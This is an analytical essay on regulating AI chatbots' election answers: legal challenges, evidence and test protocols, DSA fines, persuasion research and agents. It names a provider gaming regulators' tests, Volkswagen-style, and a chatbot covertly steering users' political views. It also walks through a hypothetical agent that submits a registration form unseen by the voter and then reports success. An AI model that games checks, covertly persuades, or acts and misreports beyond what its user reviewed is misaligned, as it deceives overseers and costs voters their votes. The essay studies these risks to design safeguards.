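**A mandatory link.** A requirement to link to a state election office may not qualify for the looser *Zauderer* test, which covers factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own services. The office's address is factual and should be uncontroversial, but it concerns the state's services. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to a California law that required clinics to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The court suggested that the state could run its own publicity campaign instead.

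A provider would certainly cite that case. The state could answer that an election office's address isn't controversial in the way abortion is, and that a poster campaign can't reach a voter at the moment a chatbot gives out a deadline. With that argument, the law would more likely than not survive, provided it requires only one short line in answers about voting procedure and nothing in answers about candidates. Section 230 shouldn't block the law, because the duty applies to the provider's own answer and not to a user's post.

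**An AI label** is the easiest duty to defend in court, but it would help voters least. It fits the looser test best because "AI wrote this answer" is a plain fact about the company's own product. Unlike a label on a parody, it wouldn't spoil a joke, and most answer engines already tell users that they are AI. The label can't be too large, though. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a health warning that would have filled a fifth of each soft drink advertisement. In a related case, a district court refused to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, and xAI has appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

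An American copy of Brazil's ban on candidate recommendations would restrict political opinion, which gets the strongest protection. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court threw out the prosecution of a newspaper editor who had published an editorial on Election Day urging people to vote a certain way. None of the exceptions for harmful falsehoods would apply, because a recommendation isn't a false statement. A ban on "indirectly" favouring a candidate would also be at least as vague as the phrase about electoral prospects that Mendez rejected.

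The state's best argument would be that a chatbot can give millions of voters the same biased advice in private, which no editorial writer could do. That might establish a compelling interest, particularly with evidence like the Dutch test. But the state would still have to explain why it couldn't instead publish its own bias tests or require companies to disclose how their engines choose candidates. The ban would survive only if courts decided that an engine's answers aren't speech and that voters have no right to receive them.

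A state can still stop its own chatbots from recommending candidates, because a government may decide what its own services tell the public. It could also put this restriction in its contract when it buys a chatbot for a county website, and the FRONTIER Act would not prevent that.

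## How a regulator could prove and punish a breach

Even a law that survives a court challenge does little for voters unless a regulator can prove that a provider broke it. The engine that told a voter the registration deadline was October 20 instead of October 5 might give the right date when an investigator asks the same question the next morning. The answers may differ because language models generate text partly at random, because the provider updated the model overnight, or because the engine drew on the voter's location, language or earlier chats. Only the voter and the provider can see the original conversation.

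Microsoft's block on Copilot's election answers in 2024 varied so much by language and over time that a regulator that tested it once, in English, would have got a false picture of what most Europeans were seeing. Stanusch and colleagues found that it stopped 93% of English questions about the European Parliament election but only 23% of Greek ones. When they retried 50 questions three months later, the share blocked in English had fallen from 90% to 30%. They typed the later questions in by hand, which might explain a little of the fall but hardly 60 points. Microsoft had given little explanation of the change, and the researchers found it by chance.

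### What each kind of evidence can show

A test account comes closest to a voter's experience. An investigator opens the ordinary app in a private browser window, connects from the right country and starts a new conversation for each question. Investigators can also pose as invented voters, as Eko did in Brazil. Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026) reports that Grok told Eko's conservative voter that choosing Lula made no sense for someone with that profile, but suggested Lula to the progressive one. A blank account might have missed both recommendations. These tests can't show how many real voters got such advice, however. A provider could also learn to recognise the tests and treat them differently, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do in emissions laboratories.

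Developer interfaces let investigators ask thousands of questions cheaply, but they often lack the consumer app's banners and safeguards. A provider could fairly object that no voter saw the answers. The interfaces are more useful for finding what causes a given answer. In Hagar's experiment with stored notes about users, a note that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. A regulator would want the provider to repeat such an experiment on its own product.

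Only the provider's logs record what voters asked and read. For designated services, the DSA (Council of the EU, 2022) lets the European Commission inspect offices, order access to databases and algorithms, and make a company keep documents. Investigators could have OpenAI find every conversation about one deadline from the week before it passed and count how many gave the wrong date. The search should run inside the company and return only totals and anonymised examples, because these conversations can reveal political opinions, which EU data protection law specially protects. The regulator also has to act before the company deletes the data. After the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, the Commission took eleven days to order TikTok to preserve data.

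A company's own documents are better evidence of what it promised than of how its engine behaves. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), the compliance plan it filed with Brazil's electoral court, has a public part and a restricted part, so the court can examine details that outsiders can't. The yearly audit under the DSA provides stronger evidence because auditors can check whether a company did what it planned. But the company pays for the audit, and the report may arrive long after the vote.

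Outside researchers are more independent and often quicker, but they can't compel a company to hand over its logs. Their results can still reach prosecutors. Brazil's federal prosecution service, the MPF, has ITS Rio's May test results in its case file.

User complaints are most useful for deciding where to investigate. They can't establish an error rate, because people who got the right date have nothing to report and many who got the wrong one don't know it. A screenshot is weak proof on its own, because someone can forge it, or tell the engine to write "October 20" and crop out the instruction. A regulator should ask for the whole conversation and check it against the provider's logs.

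### How many answers are enough

A provider might report that it tested 100 answers and found no errors. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of getting 100 correct answers in a row would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. Statisticians usually treat 5% as the cut-off, so this test can't rule out a true rate of about 3%. At that rate, an engine that answers a million questions about deadlines would get about 30,000 wrong.

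Showing that an engine has improved takes more answers, especially when errors are already rare.

| What the test has to show | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate below about 3%, with no errors found | 100 |
| Error rate below about 1%, with no errors found | 300 |
| A fall from 30% to 20% | 290 before and 290 after |
| A fall from 6% to 3% | 750 before and 750 after |
| A fall from 73% to 36% | 25 before and 25 after |

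The last three rows assume an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Each round needs roughly 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)² answers, where p and q are the rates before and after. The last row matches the fall in how often DeepSeek ranked Brazilian candidates between March and May, though ITS Rio apparently had only 11 scored answers in May.

The formula also assumes the answers are independent. Asking 29 questions ten times each gives 290 answers, but if an engine has the wrong date for one state, most of its ten answers about that state will be wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 290 answers hold about as much information as 53 independent ones. A regulator will usually learn more by asking more questions than by repeating a few.

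Sample size matters less for a duty of result. One saved answer in which Grok recommends a candidate could prove a breach of Brazil's ban, if the investigator can show that the answer is genuine. Repeating the question mainly helps the investigator find a breach. An engine that gives a prohibited answer one time in 20 has a 95% chance of giving at least one in 59 tries. Almost any engine will therefore break such a law if the regulator keeps asking, so the penalty should depend on how often the breach occurs.

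The error rate matters much more for a duty of process. Suppose a provider has told the regulator that at most 5% of its election answers are wrong. Eight errors in 100 answers would be weak evidence against that claim, because an engine with a true error rate of 5% would do at least that badly about one time in eight. Eighty errors in 1,000 would be strong evidence that the provider's figure was wrong. The regulator would still have to show that the provider had failed to look for the problem or failed to do enough about it.

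On December 3, the European Commission accused Meta of assessing the risk of scam advertisements poorly and doing too little to reduce it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It reasoned in part that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. A provider that reported the same high error rate in Greek every year could face a similar charge. OpenAI has no such history yet, so a first case against ChatGPT would need other evidence.

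### What a test should fix in advance

Nascimento (2026), in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, argues that Brazil already bans chatbots from recommending candidates and now needs public tests of whether they comply. Such tests would first need a definition of a breach.

*IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) describes a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university. The chatbots avoided recommending anyone, but they named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. Caparroz cautions that this isn't a sign of political preference, and Lula's position as sitting president may explain much of it. But Brazil's rule also bans "prioritising" candidates, and whether nearly all of these answers or hardly any breached it depends on how strictly that word is read. A regulator that chose its reading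 after seeing the results could reach whichever verdict it wanted.

A usable protocol would settle at least these points before anyone asks a question:

| Point to settle | A workable choice |
|---|---|
| What counts as a breach | A date, place or requirement that contradicts the official record; for an abstention duty, naming a preferred candidate |
| Correct answers | A list that the election authority confirms and dates, and that providers can dispute |
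| Questions | At least 300 in voters' own words, some of them secret until the test ends |
| Settings | The consumer app, in every official language, with blank accounts and several invented voters |
| Order | Random, with a few questions repeated daily to catch updates |
| Grading | Two people who don't know which engine wrote the answer |
| Pass mark | A maximum error rate, with a breach only if the result is clearly above it |
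| Records | The whole conversation, the time, the sources and, where possible, the model version |

Some of these choices follow Hagar's method. Hagar's software can run trials in random order, so that a model update halfway through isn't mistaken for a difference between two kinds of voter. It also logs model identifiers, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. The secret questions are meant to stop a provider from correcting only the answers it expects the regulator to check.

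Testing seven engines in ten languages produces 70 results. With a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, three or four would look like breaches even if every engine complied. The protocol should therefore require a second round with new questions before the regulator accuses anyone.

### Fines and the time they take

The Commission can fine a designated service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA intentionally or negligently. The fine for giving the Commission misleading information can be up to 1%. A company that ignores certain orders can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a provider with annual turnover of €20 billion, the ceilings would be €1.2 billion for the breach and about €2.7 million a day for ignoring an order. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these penalties.

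By August 2026, DSA fines totalled about €870 million, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026). None was for an election risk. The table shows the length of each case, calculated from the dates on the European Commission's enforcement list.

| Case | Opened | Outcome | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu, illegal products | October 31, 2024 | €200 million fine | 574 days |
| X, transparency rules | December 18, 2023 | €120 million fine | 718 days |
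| AliExpress, illegal products | March 14, 2024 | €550 million fine | 858 days |
| TikTok, Romanian election | December 17, 2024 | No decision yet | Almost two years so far |
| TikTok Lite, reward features | April 22, 2024 | Binding commitments, no fine | 105 days |

Brazil's official campaign before the October 2026 first round lasted seven weeks, while the fastest of the three fines took 82 weeks. After a fine, the company still has to propose an action plan to fix the problem. The Commission accepted Temu's plan five months after its fine, and X's more than seven months after.

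The TikTok case is the closest guide to an election case against an answer engine, and it isn't encouraging. Romania reran the election in May 2025, but in October 2026 the European Commission was still asking TikTok for large amounts of evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published in November 2026, concerns the feed's "rabbit hole" effect, not the election.

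A late fine can still deter a company before the next election, and the Commission has to consider repeated breaches when it sets the amount. But a quick promise to fix the problem helps voters in the current election more than a fine two years later. The DSA lets the Commission make such promises binding and punish a company that breaks them. Making a promise binding often takes a long time too. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in 2024 and ended part of them in November 2026, according to its announcement *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

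### Orders within days

The TikTok Lite case moved quickly because the Commission threatened interim measures, which are temporary orders during an investigation. The app rewarded people for watching videos, and the Commission feared it was addictive, particularly for children. TikTok suspended the rewards two days after the threat. The Commission's list includes no DSA case in which it has imposed interim measures.

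To impose interim measures, the Commission needs open proceedings, initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to users. According to *Recital 142* of the DSA, these measures exist to prevent developments that a final decision could hardly reverse. A lost vote fits that description well, although a provider could argue that "serious damage" means something else. The Commission could require ChatGPT to show the election authority's page instead of its own answers about registration until the vote is over. That would be far milder than blocking the service, which the DSA allows only as a last resort, through a court, and for a serious harm that involves a crime threatening someone's life or safety.

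The DSA gives a company at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. The DSA sets no minimum for interim measures, but general EU law would still normally require the Commission to hear the company first. If an investigator found a serious error four weeks before an election, the Commission could issue an order in time only if it already had a case open or could open one almost at once.

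Courts can move faster. In August 2020 the American political operatives Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl sent automated calls to about 85,000 people, falsely warning that voting by mail would expose them to the police and debt collectors. A civil rights group and several voters sued on October 16. Twelve days later, a federal judge in New York ordered the two men to call everyone back with a correction. The court didn't rule on their liability until 2023, but the correction went out before Election Day. The case relied on laws against voter intimidation, which wouldn't cover an honest mistake about a deadline.

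A quick order can also help in obtaining evidence. In February 2025, 17 days before Germany's parliamentary election, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data about the campaign. X contested the order, and the dispute was still unresolved when Germany voted.

An order against an answer engine should specify exactly what the provider has to change. An order to "stop misinforming voters" is too vague for a court to enforce, but an investigator can check compliance with "do not give October 20 as this year's registration deadline" within minutes by asking a few dozen test questions.

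### Who can bring a case

Under the DSA, a German voter can complain about ChatGPT to Germany's regulator, which may pass the complaint to Ireland's. A nonprofit can complain on the voter's behalf. But only the Commission can enforce the duty to assess and reduce election risks, and a complaint doesn't oblige it to open a case. Users can also seek compensation for "damage or loss" from a breach, though a court would struggle to assign a monetary value to a vote.

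EU law also lets approved consumer groups seek court orders against companies whose DSA breaches harm consumers collectively. It is uncertain whether a judge would issue one because of a poor risk assessment. National courts must also avoid rulings that could conflict with a decision the Commission is considering, so a pending Commission case might delay a quicker local one.

American federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that the requested order would remedy. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked could not seek an order against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that they were likely to choke him again. A voter who has learned the right deadline has a similar problem, because they won't rely on the engine's wrong date again and an order to correct it would help only other people.

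A state law can avoid most of this by authorising the state's attorney general or chief election official to ask a state court to order a correction. Those officials know the right date and don't need to wait for someone to lose a vote, but a drawback is that they are often politicians.

### Whether enforcement near a vote looks partisan

Most American attorneys general win office in partisan elections, and some are on the ballot in the election they would be policing. If a Democratic attorney general sued xAI in October over Grok's answers about a Republican candidate, many voters would see the lawsuit as a campaign tactic, however good the evidence was. The 2024 letter to Elon Musk was less open to that charge because one of its five signatories, Pennsylvania's Al Schmidt, is a Republican.

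The Commission may also struggle to appear neutral. It opened its TikTok case less than two weeks after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election, which Călin Georgescu had won. According to DailyBusiness.ro, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the aim was to make sure the result reflected only the voters' choice, not to decide who should win. Georgescu's supporters had little reason to be reassured, because the DSA requires national regulators to be independent but the Commission, which enforces the election duty, is a political body. American officials already denounce European fines on technology companies, so a penalty against OpenAI or X during a campaign would also start an argument about trade.

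Regulators could wait until after the vote to act. American federal prosecutors have a similar unwritten custom of avoiding public steps that could affect a candidate in roughly the last 60 days before an election. But an answer engine could keep giving wrong answers during those 60 days, which include most registration deadlines and nearly all early voting. Waiting can also favour one side if an engine's mistakes mostly affect that side's opponents.

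A regulator would do better to treat corrections and punishments differently. It should demand the correction of a wrong date at once, since no party can openly object to voters learning the right one. Fines can wait until after the count. Disputes about bias are riskier. An emergency order about bias should require clear evidence from a test protocol that the regulator published before the campaign and applied to every major engine. The regulator should also publish the results for engines that passed. These limits matter most under a strict duty of result, because a regulator that can find a breach in almost any engine by repeating its questions enough times can choose which company to embarrass.

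## Whether the duties fit more capable systems

Most of the rules described so far assume a service that answers one question from a stranger and then stops. But by late 2026 the leading engines made fewer obvious mistakes, remembered their users, could out-persuade champion debaters in a text chat and had begun to carry out tasks such as filling in forms. The table sets each of the five duties against each of these changes.

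| Duty | Rarer, less noticeable errors | Memory of the user | Stronger persuasion | Agents that act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Holds, but needs larger tests | Holds if tests include users with a history | Holds if the provider measures ordinary use | Holds if it covers actions as well as answers |
| Accuracy | Holds, and costs less to obey | Needs rewording to cover outdated personal details | Mostly fails, because true claims persuade too | Needs rewording to cover what the agent submits |
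| Provenance | Source links hold; AI labels add little | Needs rewording to disclose which memories the engine used | Needs rewording to disclose instructions to persuade | Needs rewording to show where each entry on a form came from |
| Deferral | Holds, but fewer voters may click | Holds if the stored location is current | Fails, because no authority can argue the other side | Needs rewording so that the voter sees the official form |
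| Abstention | Unaffected | Holds for recommendations, but misses tailored sources | Holds for recommendations, but misses issues and turnout | Needs rewording to cover choices the agent fills in |

### Errors that voters stop noticing

An engine that is right nearly every time can still be unreliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or sorting a list. The tasks came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every task six times. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

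| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The five most reliable models did so 86% of the time, because their errors cluster on certain questions. In an election, clustering makes a fault easier to prove, since the regulator can reproduce it, but it is worse for the affected voters, who may all live in the one state whose rule the engine gets wrong. The clusters are also narrow. When one of the top 12 models failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one, so a tester who tried a single wording would mostly have missed the problem.

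These percentages don't predict how often an engine will get a registration deadline wrong, because the researchers chose tasks that at least one model had already failed, gave the models no web search and asked nothing about elections. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes about images. But in 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. The engines that gave Arizona's old signature deadline made much the same mistake.

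The models usually expressed no doubt when they failed a task. OpenAI's models expressed doubt on 7% of the tasks they failed, Google's on 14% and Anthropic's on 39%, based on labels assigned by a model. Nobody labelled the correct answers, so expressed doubt may not be a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

A lower error rate will probably help voters, but by less than it appears to. Suppose 12% of an engine's voting answers are wrong and users catch half of the errors, so 6% of answers mislead someone. If the error rate then falls to 4%, but users have learned to trust the engine and catch only a tenth of the errors, 3.6% of answers still mislead someone. The error rate has fallen by two-thirds, but the share of answers that mislead has fallen by only 40%. If the number of users also doubles, more voters are misled than before.

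A strict accuracy duty becomes more reasonable as errors get rarer, because a provider can afford to pay for a few mistakes without refusing every election question. But risk assessment gets harder, because a provider would need about 3,000 answers without an error to show that its error rate was below 0.1%. It would also have to test the version that voters use, since a company might well run a free app at a low reasoning setting to save money. When Kelly and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Astra at such a setting, its score on the 16-answer measure fell from 92.4% to 74.3%.

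### What the engine remembers

Memory can improve an answer. An engine that has stored a voter's address can name the right congressional district, which many engines failed to do when The Washington Post asked. But people move and change their names and opinions, so the stored information may be out of date.

Stored details also affect which sources an engine cites. In Hagar's experiment, a note that the user was a Republican shifted the first three citations to the right by roughly one source in every five answers. Citations leaned left without the note, so the shift probably made them more balanced on average. A note that the user distrusted the mainstream media had a worse effect on one model, Claude Opus 5.5, which cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article, with or without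 the note, so providers can evidently avoid the problem.

An accuracy duty would not cover most of this, because every sentence in a tailored answer can be true. An abstention duty would not cover it either, unless the engine named a favourite. Requiring identical sources for everyone would be a crude remedy, because some tailoring corrects a lean. A better provenance duty would require the engine to disclose any stored detail it used, with a line such as "I used your Ohio address and your interest in Fox News", and offer to answer again without it. The provider might not always know which details changed the answer, but it knows which ones it gave the model.

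The main danger with deferral is that the engine may rely on an old location. An engine could comply with a badly drafted law by linking to the election office in a state the voter has left. The law should require a link to the office for where the voter lives now, and the engine should prompt the voter for a location if it is unclear.

### Persuasion in experiments

Two large studies of AI persuasion came out in December 2025. The first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*), had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points.

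Instructing the models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than only telling them to persuade. Training them to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than one percentage point, which is surprising because much of the public worry is about personalised propaganda.

More persuasive systems tended to be less accurate. Only 62% of the GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 29.7% of claims inaccurate, almost double the average. But the false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because one model persuaded people no better when told to invent information than when told to use real facts. An accuracy duty would therefore probably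 leave most of the persuasion in place, even if it removed every false claim.

In the Nature study by Hause Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, two months before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that roughly a third of the American effect remained a month later. They put the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote.

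In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. A regulator that enforced an accuracy duty even-handedly might therefore correct one side more often, and would have trouble convincing that side's supporters that it was fair.

Later experiments compared AI with human persuaders. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In one, chatbots increased support for a pro-immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Instructing a model to use facts did not always make it more persuasive, and it made GPT-4.1 considerably less so.

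Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage over debaters who had also received coaching disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words, compared with its normal average of 294. So a provider could probably make its engine less persuasive by keeping political answers short, though voters would also learn less from them.

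*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause. The versions that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

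That finding exposes a gap in abstention duties. An engine could help a candidate without recommending anyone by encouraging only that candidate's supporters to vote. Signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, so the effect on turnout could be far smaller. But a rule requiring engines to show any voting reminder to all users alike would be easy to test with invented voter profiles.

### Why the effects may be smaller in ordinary use

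Participants in most of these experiments were paid to discuss politics with an AI. In Lin's study, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. Outside a study, most people would have closed the chat or asked about something else.

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive chat moved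 a different group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten participants in the covert group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added features to prompt more talk about economics. Participants whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings to make the argument weren't persuaded any more than the others, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a full argument. Some participants also noticed the bias, and the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to recommend it to a friend.

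Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting and about 0.01% included requests for a voting recommendation. The experiment may still understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers deliberately gave the model restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. They also tested one policy rather than a candidate, though they expect the effect in a heated election to be even smaller.

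The result is reassuring about hidden steering of people who ask for recipes, but less so about a voter like Taylor, who brought up the Los Angeles primary and asked for advice. Taylor's conversation was more like the laboratory ones, although as far as anyone knows Claude had no instruction to favour Karen Bass. An abstention duty is aimed at the small group of voters who ask for advice like this, and it remains useful for them.

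A duty to disclose hidden steering would work better than a label that only identifies the chatbot as a machine. Earlier experiments found that such labels did little to reduce persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that people seem to be less persuaded by a chatbot they think is politically biased. A law could require providers to disclose any instruction or training meant to change users' political views. Outside auditors could help enforce it, because covert persuasion must eventually appear in the chatbot's answers.

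### An agent that registers a voter at an old address

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task, for example by opening websites and filling in forms. No published test appears to show how often agents complete voter registrations correctly, so this section has to use a hypothetical example.

Dana has never registered to vote. In May she moves to another county in the same state. In September, well before the October 5 deadline, she tells her assistant, "Register me to vote." The assistant has her old address from a furniture order in 2025. It opens the state's registration site, enters that address, ticks the box declaring that the information is true, submits the form and replies, "You're registered." The address matches her driving licence, so the election office accepts it. In November her name isn't on the list at her new polling place. Depending on the state, she may have to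 vote in her old county or cast a provisional ballot that officials later reject. If the assistant had also ordered a postal ballot, the ballot would have gone to her old flat, and the post office generally doesn't forward ballots.

The assistant told Dana nothing false, since she was registered. The false statement was on the form that went to the election office. American law punishes people who knowingly submit false registrations, but neither Dana nor the provider knew the address was wrong. The 48-hour correction duty proposed earlier wouldn't help either, because the election office had no way of knowing that she had moved.

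The accuracy principle in European data protection law fits this case better than it fits a wrong deadline, because an address is personal data. In France, where people who move have to register again, a voter in Dana's position could complain to the regulator, but the complaint might not restore her vote.

The agent would technically have satisfied a deferral duty by going straight to the official site, but Dana never saw the site. The duty should require the agent to stop at the last page and let the voter check and submit the form. A provenance duty should similarly require the agent to show the source of each entry. Dana already knew that AI had filled in the form, so a notice saying so would not have helped her, but she would probably have spotted the mistake if she had seen "14 Elm Street, from your furniture order in March 2025."

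People often click through a page of details without reading it, so the agent should ask directly about anything old or uncertain. Voters who can't easily use the official site, perhaps because of a disability, benefit most from an agent that does everything. The law could let them approve the form by voice or in the chat, as long as the agent reads out each entry first.

Such rules have precedents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, people can sometimes undo a mistake made while dealing with a company's automated system if the system gave them no chance to correct it. Florida requires organisations that collect voters' registration forms to deliver them within ten days. A provider whose agent submits thousands of forms is doing similar work, even if legislators did not have software in mind when they wrote that rule.

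The provider's risk assessment should cover the whole task. If registering to vote takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes only about 90% of registrations without a mistake. The state's website would catch some errors, such as a missing licence number, but not a real address where the user no longer lives. Tests should therefore include invented users who have moved, changed their names or registered before.

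Ballot plans raise the abstention question again. Brazilians often take a slip of paper into the booth with their candidates' numbers on it, and in 2026 they had six votes to cast. An agent that chooses the numbers has recommended six candidates, even if it never says so. Brazil's ban is probably broad enough to cover this, but a new law should cover it expressly. The agent could still copy down choices the voter has already made.

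### Rules for the most capable models

The EU and some American states have also written rules for the most powerful models, whatever people use them for. The EU rules cover some political manipulation, while the state rules cover almost no election harm.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code. xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

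The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, and it mentions damage to democratic processes. A company that secretly trained its model to favour one party would be a clear example, but an answer that gave the wrong registration deadline by mistake would not, because the error isn't strategic. Signatories must test for the risk before release, so experiments like Hackenburg's could become routine, but each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk.

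Giving voters a wrong deadline might still count as a serious incident under the AI Act, because the definition includes breaches of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects voting in European Parliament and local elections. The argument that a chatbot's mistake breaches such an obligation is weak, but a provider that misdirected thousands of voters would be wise to report it.

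California's SB 53 much more clearly excludes wrong answers about elections. It requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. An answer engine could give a million people the wrong election date without meeting this definition, because a lost vote is neither an injury nor property damage. Even a model that hacked into a state's voter roll would probably not meet it, since the damage would still have to reach the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also measures harm in casualties and money.

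Even if legislators added election harm to these definitions, the laws would still cover the wrong systems, because California and New York count only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is below that threshold, but they found its March 2025 version more persuasive than Grok 3, which was well above it. They also used a second model to pick the most persuasive replies from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B took roughly 7.5 × 10²³ operations to train, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

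### Whether to regulate the function or the model

These numbers support tying election duties to what a service does. A county website with a cheap chatbot can give voters the wrong deadline as easily as a frontier model can, and its visitors may trust it more. Capability is also a poor guide to reliability. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon was more reliable than its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. Regulators can check what a service does by asking it questions, but they mostly have to rely on the developer to learn how much computing power went into a model.

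However, functions are hard to define. The Commission designated ChatGPT for its search function, and it is unclear whether that includes an agent that fills in a form. ChatGPT also keeps gaining functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that, weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. The EU's "intended to influence" test for high-risk systems depends instead on a purpose that a general chatbot's provider will deny having.

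The best argument for duties on the model is that some faults begin there. A county that buys a chatbot can't see how the developer trained it and can't retrain it. If the developer has made the model more persuasive, every service built on it inherits the change, and a regulator that checked only the services would have to find the same fault in hundreds of places. Vargiu and Nai want regulation to cover how companies train and optimise models as well as what the models write. They are concerned about who controls a technology that may sway opinions more than most campaign tools can.

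The two approaches suit different harms. Whether a service gives wrong deadlines or botches registrations depends on its search, official data, memory and form design. The law should therefore place duties to prevent these errors on any service that answers voting questions or submits election forms for the public, with lighter paperwork for small providers. Persuasion depends more on training, so developers should have to disclose any training meant to change political views and test its effects. That duty should begin when a company trains a model to persuade, however small the model. It would cover a campaign consultant who tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on a rented computer, though finding that consultant before the election would be difficult.
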